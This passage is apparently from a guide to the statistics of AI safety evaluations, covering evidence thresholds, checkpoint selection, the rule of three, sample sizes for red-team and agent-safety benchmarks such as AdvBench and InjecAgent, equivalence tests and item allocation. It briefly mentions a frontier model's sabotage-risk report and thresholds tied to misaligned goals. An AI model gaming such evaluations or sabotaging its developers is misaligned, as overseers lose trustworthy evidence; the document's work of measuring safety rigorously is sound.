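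Kaur bases the required strength of evidence on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds before the test that the model is unsafe are O. The developer should then release the model only if the results are at least L × O times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. With L = 100 and even odds, the required factor is 100. The running example's score is only about seven times as likely from a model at 0.88 as from one at 0.84. That ratio depends on which two models one compares, but a factor of 100 is a much tougher standard than the usual 95%.

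### Testing until something passes

All these rates assume a single test. Developers can test many checkpoints, meaning versions of a model saved during training, and release one that passes. Suppose they test five checkpoints, each with a true composite of 0.84, on fresh items. The chance that at least one scores 0.85 or more is 85%, compared with 32% for a single checkpoint. Under the "shown safe" rule, the chance of a wrong pass rises from 2% to 8%. If all five have a true composite of exactly 0.85, it rises from 5% to 23%.

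Using the same items for every checkpoint weakens the effect, because the checkpoints' scores then share much of their error. If two thirds of the error variance is common to all five, the 85% falls to about 58%. But developers who repeatedly choose checkpoints by their results on the same items may end up with a model that does better on those items than on similar ones.

The winning score is also too high on average. When five equally good checkpoints are each tested on fresh items, the best score is on average about 1.16 standard errors above the true value, or 0.025 in the running example. Messing discusses the same problem on leaderboards, where a developer can enter several variants and keep the best result. Using Chatbot Arena data, he found that evaluations designed to average out judge and wording effects reduced the room for inflating scores this way by roughly 43%.

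Testers can divide the 5% error rate by the number of tests. With five tests, each would use a 99% lower limit, which is 2.33 standard errors below the score, or 0.832 in the running example. If enough items are available, a better method is to choose the checkpoint on one set of items and test it once on another. That test keeps its 5% error rate no matter how many checkpoints the testers compared on the first set.

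Testers may similarly be tempted to add items and check again when the verdict is undecided. If they add items in five equal batches and stop as soon as the one-sided limit clears the threshold, a model whose true score equals the threshold passes about 13% of the time. They can avoid this by fixing the final number of items in advance or by using stricter limits at the earlier checks.

Comparing a model's scores with several thresholds doesn't always require a correction for multiple tests. Suppose a model must pass every test, and each test has a 5% error rate. A model whose true score is below any one threshold passes that test at most 5% of the time, so it passes the whole set no more often than that. Requiring every pass also makes good models fail more often, since a model with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests passes all five only 33% of the time. False results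 become more likely when any single result can trigger a conclusion. With 12 hazard categories and a 5% error rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% if the errors are independent.

### Rare failures

A composite's error bar gives very little information about rare, severe failures. If the model in the running example had complied with one more of the 200 harmful requests, the composite would have been lower by 0.0015, or 7% of its standard error, whether the request concerned shoplifting or nerve gas. Severe failures therefore need a separate test with its own threshold.

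Suppose 40 of the 200 requests concern weapons of mass destruction and the model refused them all. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but the binomial distribution gives an exact upper bound. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

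For 40 requests, the bound is 7.2%. The clean result is still compatible with a model that helps with one such request in 14.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in 1983. It shows at once that ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 clean trials. The exact number is 299, because 0.99²⁹⁸ is just above 0.05 and 0.99²⁹⁹ just below it. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. (These are one-sided bounds. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n.)

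If one trial fails, the testers need 473 trials to bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 1%, and they have to plan for that possibility before they start. A judge that misses failures also raises the bound. If it misses 16.4% of them, 299 answers with no detected failures give an upper bound of about 1.2% on the true failure rate.

Even a real 1% bound may be poor protection. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

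### An audit of eight red-team suites

Kaur's July 2026 audit compares the size of eight test suites with the size that safety claims require. It covers bounding one model's harm rate and detecting that one model is safer than another.

The second task takes far more prompts. Suppose the old model's harm rate, p₁, is 1% and the new one's, p₂, is 0.5%. With n prompts per model, the difference between the measured rates has a variance of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n. A one-sided 5% test detects a difference when it exceeds 1.645 standard errors. To do so 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.842 standard errors larger. Solving for n gives the standard sample-size formula:

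n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The term in square brackets is 0.014875 and the squared difference is 0.000025. With unrounded multipliers, the result is 3,679 prompts per model, which matches Kaur's figure and is more than any of the eight suites has.

Power is the chance of detecting a real difference. Kaur estimated it from 8,000 simulated tests at each setting, and the formula gives similar answers for this halving from 1% to 0.5%:

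| Suite | Prompts | Power in Kaur's simulation | Power from the formula | Upper bound after zero failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 16% | 1.19% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 20% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 24% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 59% | 0.14% |

A developer who halved the harm rate would thus have less than one chance in four of showing it with AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests. But getting no harmful responses to the same 520 prompts would comfortably rule out a rate of 1%. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks are informative, as long as developers say which claim their results support.

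The table compares only the sizes of the suites. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for all of them, although they measure different things. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure excessive refusal, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

Ruling out a 1% failure rate is also only weak evidence that the true rate is as low as 0.5%. A model with a 0.5% rate has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, compared with 5% for a model at 1%, so the clean result is only about 4.5 times as likely from the safer model. Raising that ratio to the factor of 100 from the cost calculation takes 915 clean trials. Distinguishing 0.05% from 0.1% by the same factor takes 9,204.

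Kaur's main figures are correct, apart from two slips. The two-sided sample-size calculation gives 4,671 prompts when rounded up, not 4,670. The more important slip is in a table caption, which says current suites support every listed claim at a harm rate of 1%. The strongest of those claims needs the 915 clean trials, and of the five suites whose sizes the text gives, only SafetyBench is large enough.

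#### The assumption of independent trials

Kaur's calculations treat prompts as independent, though Kaur acknowledges that they often aren't. Kaur advises against putting an effective number of items into the exact bound, because that number isn't a count of trials. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between groups, is more suitable.

Suppose the prompts come in groups of ten with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. Under the beta-binomial model, ruling out a 1% rate takes 43 clean groups, or 430 prompts instead of 299. With a correlation of 0.3, it takes 700 prompts. Multiplying 299 by the design effect would give about 570 and 1,100, so that shortcut overstates the number of prompts needed here.

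The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. By Kaur's measures, prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

#### When no feasible test is large enough

For very rare harms, adding prompts stops being practical. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean trials. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a run of 100,000 clean trials is less than twice as likely from a model with half the rate as from a model with the full rate. Kaur concludes that claims about such harms have to rest on other evidence.

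One option is to use a test that separates safe from unsafe models more sharply. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would break an unsafe model in 90% of campaigns and a safe one in 10%. A single failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is safe. That is as much evidence for safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure give for a failure rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%. Kaur made up the attackers' success rates to illustrate the calculation, and real ones would have to come from trials on models already known to be safe or unsafe. Each campaign counts as one trial, even though it includes hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depends on what happened before.

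### Thresholds in published frameworks

MLCommons bases its AILuminate grades on the measured score, without an interval or safety margin, although its results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, warns of "substantial uncertainty". The paper *AILuminate* lists possible improvements to the grading, including better estimates of the judge's error and estimates of other errors.

The top grade, "Excellent", requires at most 0.1% violating responses. MLCommons keeps 12,000 private prompts for the official test, so a system could earn the grade with up to 12 violations. If the prompts are independent and the judge makes no mistakes, a system with a true rate of 0.15% would still earn it about 9% of the time. A rule that required the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate to be below 0.1% would allow at most six violations.

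*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* uses the same cut-off for a baseline of 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards. One violation gives a rate of 0.38%, which is above the cut-off, so a system needs zero violations to earn "Excellent". Even with zero violations, the upper bound on the true rate is 1.1%. If the judge made no errors, a system with a true rate of 0.3% would still get this result 45% of the time. For a single hazard, the upper bound after 24 responses without a violation is 11.7%. MLCommons recognises that this baseline is the smallest sample in the benchmark and plans to improve it.

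The judge makes an absolute cut-off even harder to interpret. At the error rates MLCommons reports, its judges would flag at least 37.9% of any set of answers, but they flagged only 11.1% of the baseline answers and 18.7% of the answers to jailbreaks. The published error rates therefore can't apply to the benchmark's own responses, and using them to correct the scores would give negative rates.

Capability thresholds can be stated mainly in words, as they are in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8. One threshold concerns AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another does include a number. It concerns AI progress at double the previous fastest sustained rate, for reasons plausibly linked to the automation of research. The table of thresholds gives no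 confidence level or sample size, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Under the policy's industry-wide recommendations, developers should make "a strong argument" that their systems won't cause the harm in question. This is the "shown safe" rule with human judgement instead of a statistical limit. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations if its competitors don't.

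A version of the undecided verdict arose in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Under its policy at the time, crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

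## Working out how many items are needed

The running example scored 0.881 against a requirement of 0.85, and a standard error of 0.021 left the verdict undecided. Testers can run the delta method backwards to find out how many items would have settled it. The plan has five steps:

1. State the claim and the margin that matters.
2. Estimate the slopes and item variances from a pilot or from earlier results.
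3. Multiply each variance by its design effect, the factor by which related items inflate it.
4. Solve for the number of items in each component.
5. Check that the interval will be trustworthy at those numbers.

### From the margin to the number of items

Let h be the largest half-width that the claim can tolerate. For a threshold claim, h is the distance between the expected score and the threshold. Component k has slope dₖ, item variance σₖ², design effect Dₖ and nₖ items. A 95% interval is narrow enough if

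Σ dₖ² σₖ² Dₖ / nₖ ≤ (h/z)², with z = 1.96.

In the running example h is 0.0311, so the composite's variance can be at most (0.0311/1.96)² = 0.000252. With unrelated items, every design effect is 1:

| Component | Slope² × item variance | Items | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 0.0045 | 200 | 0.000023 |
| Harmless requests answered | 0.0096 | 150 | 0.000064 |
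| Agent tasks completed safely | 0.0216 | 60 | 0.000359 |

The total of 0.000446 exceeds the allowance of 0.000252. The two sets of requests account for 0.000087 of that allowance, which leaves 0.000165 for the agent tasks. The suite therefore needs 131 agent tasks (0.0216/0.000165) instead of 60.

With 131 tasks the interval just clears 0.85 if the new results match the old ones exactly. But a model with a true composite of 0.881 will score below 0.881 about half the time, so this plan gives it only an even chance of passing. For an 80% chance, the margin has to cover another 0.84 standard errors, which means replacing 1.96 with 2.80. That takes about 590 agent tasks. (With a one-sided 95% limit, the two numbers are 80 and 310.)

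Halving the margin quadruples the required number of items. If the true composite is 0.87 rather than 0.881, an 80% chance of passing takes about two and a half times as many items, even when testers divide them among the components in the best way. Because a pilot score is uncertain, testers should plan for the smallest margin at which they would still want a good model to pass, not the one they observed in the pilot.

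### Dividing a budget among the components

One more item in component k lowers the composite's variance by dₖ²σₖ²Dₖ/[nₖ(nₖ + 1)]. In the original suite, one more agent task lowers it 14 times as much as one more harmless request and 52 times as much as one more harmful request. This advantage shrinks as agent tasks are added, so adding only agent tasks does not minimise the total number of items needed.

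Testers with a fixed budget should keep moving money to wherever it reduces the variance most. They can stop when the last dollar buys the same reduction everywhere. If an item in component k costs costₖ, that happens when dₖ²σₖ²Dₖ/(nₖ² costₖ) is equal for all components, so

nₖ ∝ |dₖ| σₖ √(Dₖ / costₖ).

Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper on sampling from groups of different sizes. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) applies it to model evaluation. It shows that when items cost the same, adding one item at a time where it helps most gives the best possible division at every budget.

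If all items cost the same, the best division of the running example's 410 items is 88 harmful requests, 129 harmless requests and 193 agent tasks. This reduces the standard error from 0.021 to 0.015 and gives an interval from 0.851 to 0.911, which just clears the threshold without any extra items. The result is marginal, since the lower end is 0.847 when the interval is computed on the logit scale.

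Testers don't need the exact optimum, since an equal split of about 137 items each gives a standard error of 0.016. The original design may also be reasonable if agent tasks are expensive. If an agent task costs 16 times as much as a single prompt, the best split of the same budget is 117 harmful requests, 169 harmless ones and 64 agent tasks, which barely improves the standard error.

The gain can also be modest within one benchmark. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped the questions of a knowledge test by how uncertain a small model was about them, then used the groups to test a larger model. The average squared error was 84% of that from purely random sampling when group sizes followed Neyman's rule, and 91% when they were equal.

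### What a small pilot can get wrong

The allocation rule needs each component's standard deviation, and a small pilot can estimate it very badly when failures are rare. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests will often refuse all 20 in a pilot. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the rule assigns that component no further items.

Morikawa and colleagues tested a two-stage plan for estimating a text classifier's error rate on a pool of online comments, which they grouped by the classifier's confidence. The plan used a small pilot to estimate each group's standard deviation, then divided the remaining labels among the groups accordingly. Its mean squared error rose from 1.3 times that of the ideal allocation with 100 labels to 15.7 times with 2,000. When labels were divided equally among the groups, the mean squared error was never more than about 21% above the ideal.

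Their own method draws a plausible variance for each group from a posterior distribution before choosing each new item, so a group whose pilot items all passed still gets sampled. It stayed within about 8% of the ideal. A simpler precaution is to add one pass and one failure to each pilot result before estimating the standard deviation. For 20 passes out of 20, this gives 0.21, close to the true value of 0.22.

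Morikawa and colleagues also recommend a minimum quota for every group, because optimizing one average can leave too few items in a group that matters for safety. In the running example, the new division more than halves the number of harmful requests, which is fine for the composite but a problem for anyone who also wants to report the refusal rate.

### Planning with related items

If the agent tasks come in groups of five that share an environment, with the design effect of 2.2 from earlier, the number of tasks needed to clear 0.85 rises from 131 to 288, or 58 environments. An 80% chance of clearing it requires about 1,300 tasks from 260 environments. The best division of 410 items becomes 72, 105 and 233, with a standard error of 0.019. The interval is then 0.844 to 0.918, so its lower end now falls below the 0.85 threshold.

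Testers could instead use 131 environments with one task each. Which plan is cheaper depends on what an environment costs to build. If a new environment costs C and each task in it costs c, the cheapest number of tasks per environment is

m = √[ (C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ ],

where ρ is the intraclass correlation. With ρ = 0.3 and an environment that costs ten times as much as a task, m is 4.8, so groups of five are about right. If environments are nearly free, one task in each is best.

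Qiu gives an example with templates of school mathematics questions. A team can use up to 100 problems and wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points. From his pilot data, he predicts 3.9 points for 50 templates with two problems each and 6.4 points for 20 templates with five each, so 50 templates are enough. A team with only 20 templates can't reach the target by writing more problems for each, because going from five to ten per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

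A pilot can take more model calls than the evaluation it is meant to plan. Qiu's took 2,560, compared with 1,600 for one 100-problem evaluation, so it is worth running only if testers reuse the result. A developer who evaluates many checkpoints needs no separate pilot, because each run supplies data for planning the next. If testers run only part of a suite as the pilot, Miller advises drawing whole groups of related questions, so that the pilot captures how they vary together.

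### Estimating, detecting and showing equivalence

The plan so far covers one model and a fixed threshold. Developers also want to show that a new version is safer than the old one, or that an update did not make the model less safe. Supporting either claim takes more items than estimating one model's score with the same precision.

The table applies all three to the running example. It assumes that both versions answer the same items, that their composites have the same variance, and that the errors in the two composites have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference then equals the variance of one composite. The totals assume that items are unrelated, cost the same, and are divided among the components in the best way.

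| Claim | Largest standard error allowed | Total items |
|---|---|---|
| The composite is known to within ±0.03 | 0.03/1.96 = 0.0153 | 416 |
| Two versions differ, if the true difference is 0.03 (80% chance) | 0.03/2.80 = 0.0107 | 850 |
| Two versions are within 0.03 of each other, if they are truly equal (80% chance) | 0.03/2.93 = 0.0103 | 928 |

#### Detecting a difference

Miller's formula for a difference δ between models A and B is

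n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance, across items, of the difference between the two models' pass rates. The other two terms measure the randomness in the models' answers, and they shrink as K, the number of times each model answers every item, increases.

Giving both models the same items makes ω² smaller, because hard items lower both scores and much of that shared variation cancels. Developers don't need to write new items to get this reduction. Miller assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, each with a variance of 1/12, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores. Unpaired, the variance of the difference is 1/6. He puts the paired variance at 1/9, a reduction of one third, but his own formula gives 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, a reduction of one half. A reduction of one third would require a correlation of 1/3. Detecting a 3-point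 difference takes 969 items with his figure and 727 with the corrected one.

Collecting several answers per item can also help. With 198 items, ω² = 1/9 and substantial randomness in the answers, the smallest difference that the test detects 80% of the time falls from about 13 points with one answer per item to 7.6 points with ten.

#### Showing equivalence

Finding no significant difference between two models does not show that they are equivalent, because a test with few enough items will never find one. To show equivalence, testers declare a margin m in advance and run two one-sided tests, one to show that the new model is not worse by m or more and the other to show that it is not better by m or more. The new model passes both if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

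In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) calculated how many items this takes for models compressed by storing their weights less precisely. From public item-by-item results, he collected 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task.

For pass/fail items, each item contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference between the models. If the gains and losses are equally common, the variance of this contribution is simply p_d, the share of items on which exactly one of the two models passes. Singh's formula is

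n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p_d / m².

The typical p_d was 12%, about five times the typical change in the score, because most gains and losses cancel. The two scores were identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the models passed different items.

The formula has a flaw. It gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of success, but a model has to pass both. If the models are truly equal, the chance of passing both is only 60%. An 80% chance requires 1.282 in place of 0.842, or about 39% more items. For a margin of 2 percentage points:

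| Benchmark | Items on which only one model passes | Singh's number | Number for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons (median) | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU, with a median score of 0.37 compared with 0.49, but it needs about a third as many items. Question difficulty affects the number of items needed only through how often compression changes the outcome, which happened three times as often on MMLU. Treating the two models' results as independent would ignore this and raise the median number of items needed from 1,855 to 7,722.

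All these numbers assume the true difference is zero. If the compressed model is really 1 point worse and the margin is 2 points, the true difference is only 1 point from the margin, and the median rises to about 7,400 items. Singh found a median score change of 0.9 points even in recent releases from a commercial vendor, though part of that is noise.

Singh's data come from capability benchmarks, and refusals may be more or less stable under compression than answers to science questions. He warns against extending the numbers to other benchmarks. A developer who wants to claim that an update left safety unchanged should first measure p_d on a few hundred safety items and use that value in the formula.

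### Will the interval be trustworthy at those numbers?

A planned number of items can give a narrow interval that misses the true value too often. The table shows how often the ordinary 95% interval for one pass/fail component contains the true pass rate. The delta method uses the same standard error as this interval. The figures come from the binomial distribution.

| Items | True rate 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
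|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94% | 88% | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 93% | 88% | 63% |
| 200 | 94% | 93% | 93% | 87% |
| 500 | 95% | 94% | 93% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| 2,500 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A hundred items are nearly enough when the true rate is 0.80 but far too few when it is 0.99. A fixed minimum such as "a few hundred", below which Bowyer and colleagues reject the normal approximation, therefore can't suit every safety test.

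Coverage does not rise steadily with the number of items. At a true rate of 0.95, it is higher with 50 items than with 100. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives an extreme case at a failure rate of 0.5%, where coverage is 94.5% with 591 items and 79.2% with 592. The drop occurs because failures come in whole numbers. After exactly one failure in 591 items, the interval for the failure rate extends just past 0.5%, but with 592 items it stops just short. About 15% of such tests have exactly one failure, and at 592 items their intervals all miss the true rate. Coverage then recovers slowly until 954 items, when the intervals from tests with two failures also fall short of 0.5%.

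There is therefore no single minimum. Cochran's rule, an old guideline from survey sampling, at least adapts to the pass rate. As Kott and Levine (2024), in *Exploring a skewness conjecture*, state it, the ordinary interval is reasonable when n is more than 25 times the squared skewness of the scores. For pass/fail items that means

n > 25 × (1 − 2p)² / [p(1 − p)],

or 57 items at a true rate of 0.80, 178 at 0.90, 427 at 0.95 and 2,426 at 0.99. In the table, coverage near those sizes is between 93% and 95%. Except at 0.80, each of these sizes corresponds to roughly 20 expected failures.

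Many textbooks ask for only five or ten. Brown and colleagues prove that if np(1 − p) is as low as 10, coverage can be 92.6% or lower no matter how many items the test has. They also object to rules based on the number of failures observed, because coverage is a property of a procedure across all its possible results. They recommend using a better interval from the start, either Wilson or Jeffreys for tests of up to 40 items. For longer tests, they recommend a simple adjustment that adds two passes and two failures before applying the ordinary formula.

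A composite is less erratic than its parts because it can take many more values, none of them very likely. It can also tolerate one weak component if the others dominate. After the reallocation, the 88 harmful requests have only about four expected failures, too few for an ordinary interval on their own. But the composite's errors are slightly less skewed than before, and its coverage is again about 94%, according to an approximation based on that skewness. As before, most of the intervals that miss are too high, so a threshold claim is less reliable than the 94% suggests.

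### When more items cannot be had

Agent tasks are expensive, and published sets are often small. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks, using 44 harmful behaviours from AgentHarm, 100 items from AgentDojo, 300 from InjecAgent and 571 stored records from R-Judge. At a pass rate of 0.80, 44 unrelated pass/fail items give an interval of ±12 points, and 300 give ±4.5 points.

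Before writing more tasks, testers should check whether more tasks would reduce the error enough. Any variance that extra items don't reduce must first be subtracted from the total allowed. When a judge with 200 human labels grades the agent tasks in the running example, clearing 0.85 takes 500 tasks instead of 131. If the other two sets and the labels stay as they are, no number of agent tasks gives an 80% chance of clearing it, so the money should go to labels. Anand found a similar limit for rankings. With a single judge, the smallest detectable difference between systems levelled off at 0.40 to 1.09 points on a five-point scale, depending on the prompts. The median of 60 improvements he collected from published papers was 0.28.

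If the shortage is real, running the existing tasks several times makes up part of it. Under the earlier split between item choice and answer randomness, the running example would clear 0.85 with eight attempts at each of its 60 tasks. That means 480 runs in place of 131 new tasks, which makes sense only if tasks are hard to write and cheap to run.

Knowing how difficult the items are can also reduce the number needed. When Qiu drew 40 software tasks from two repositories, the score had a standard deviation of 9.0 points. Grouping the tasks by how often other systems solved them, and weighting the groups to match the full benchmark, lowered the standard deviation to about 5.5 points. Testers need other systems' results to do this, and the weights have to match the population the claim is about.

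If a test has too few items to support a claim, developers should follow Singh's advice for equivalence, which also applies to the other claims. They can collect more items, widen the margin and state it, or report the difference with its interval without calling it certified. They should choose any wider margin before they see the results, for the same reason that they should fix the threshold in advance. They can also limit the claim to the tasks in the suite, for which two attempts per task gave a standard error of 0.029 instead of 0.043.

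Very small test sets may not support any interval worth reporting. Arawjo set his software to give no statistics below 15 items, a cutoff he bases loosely on his simulations. Below that size, a list of the tasks the model failed, with transcripts, is more useful than a percentage.
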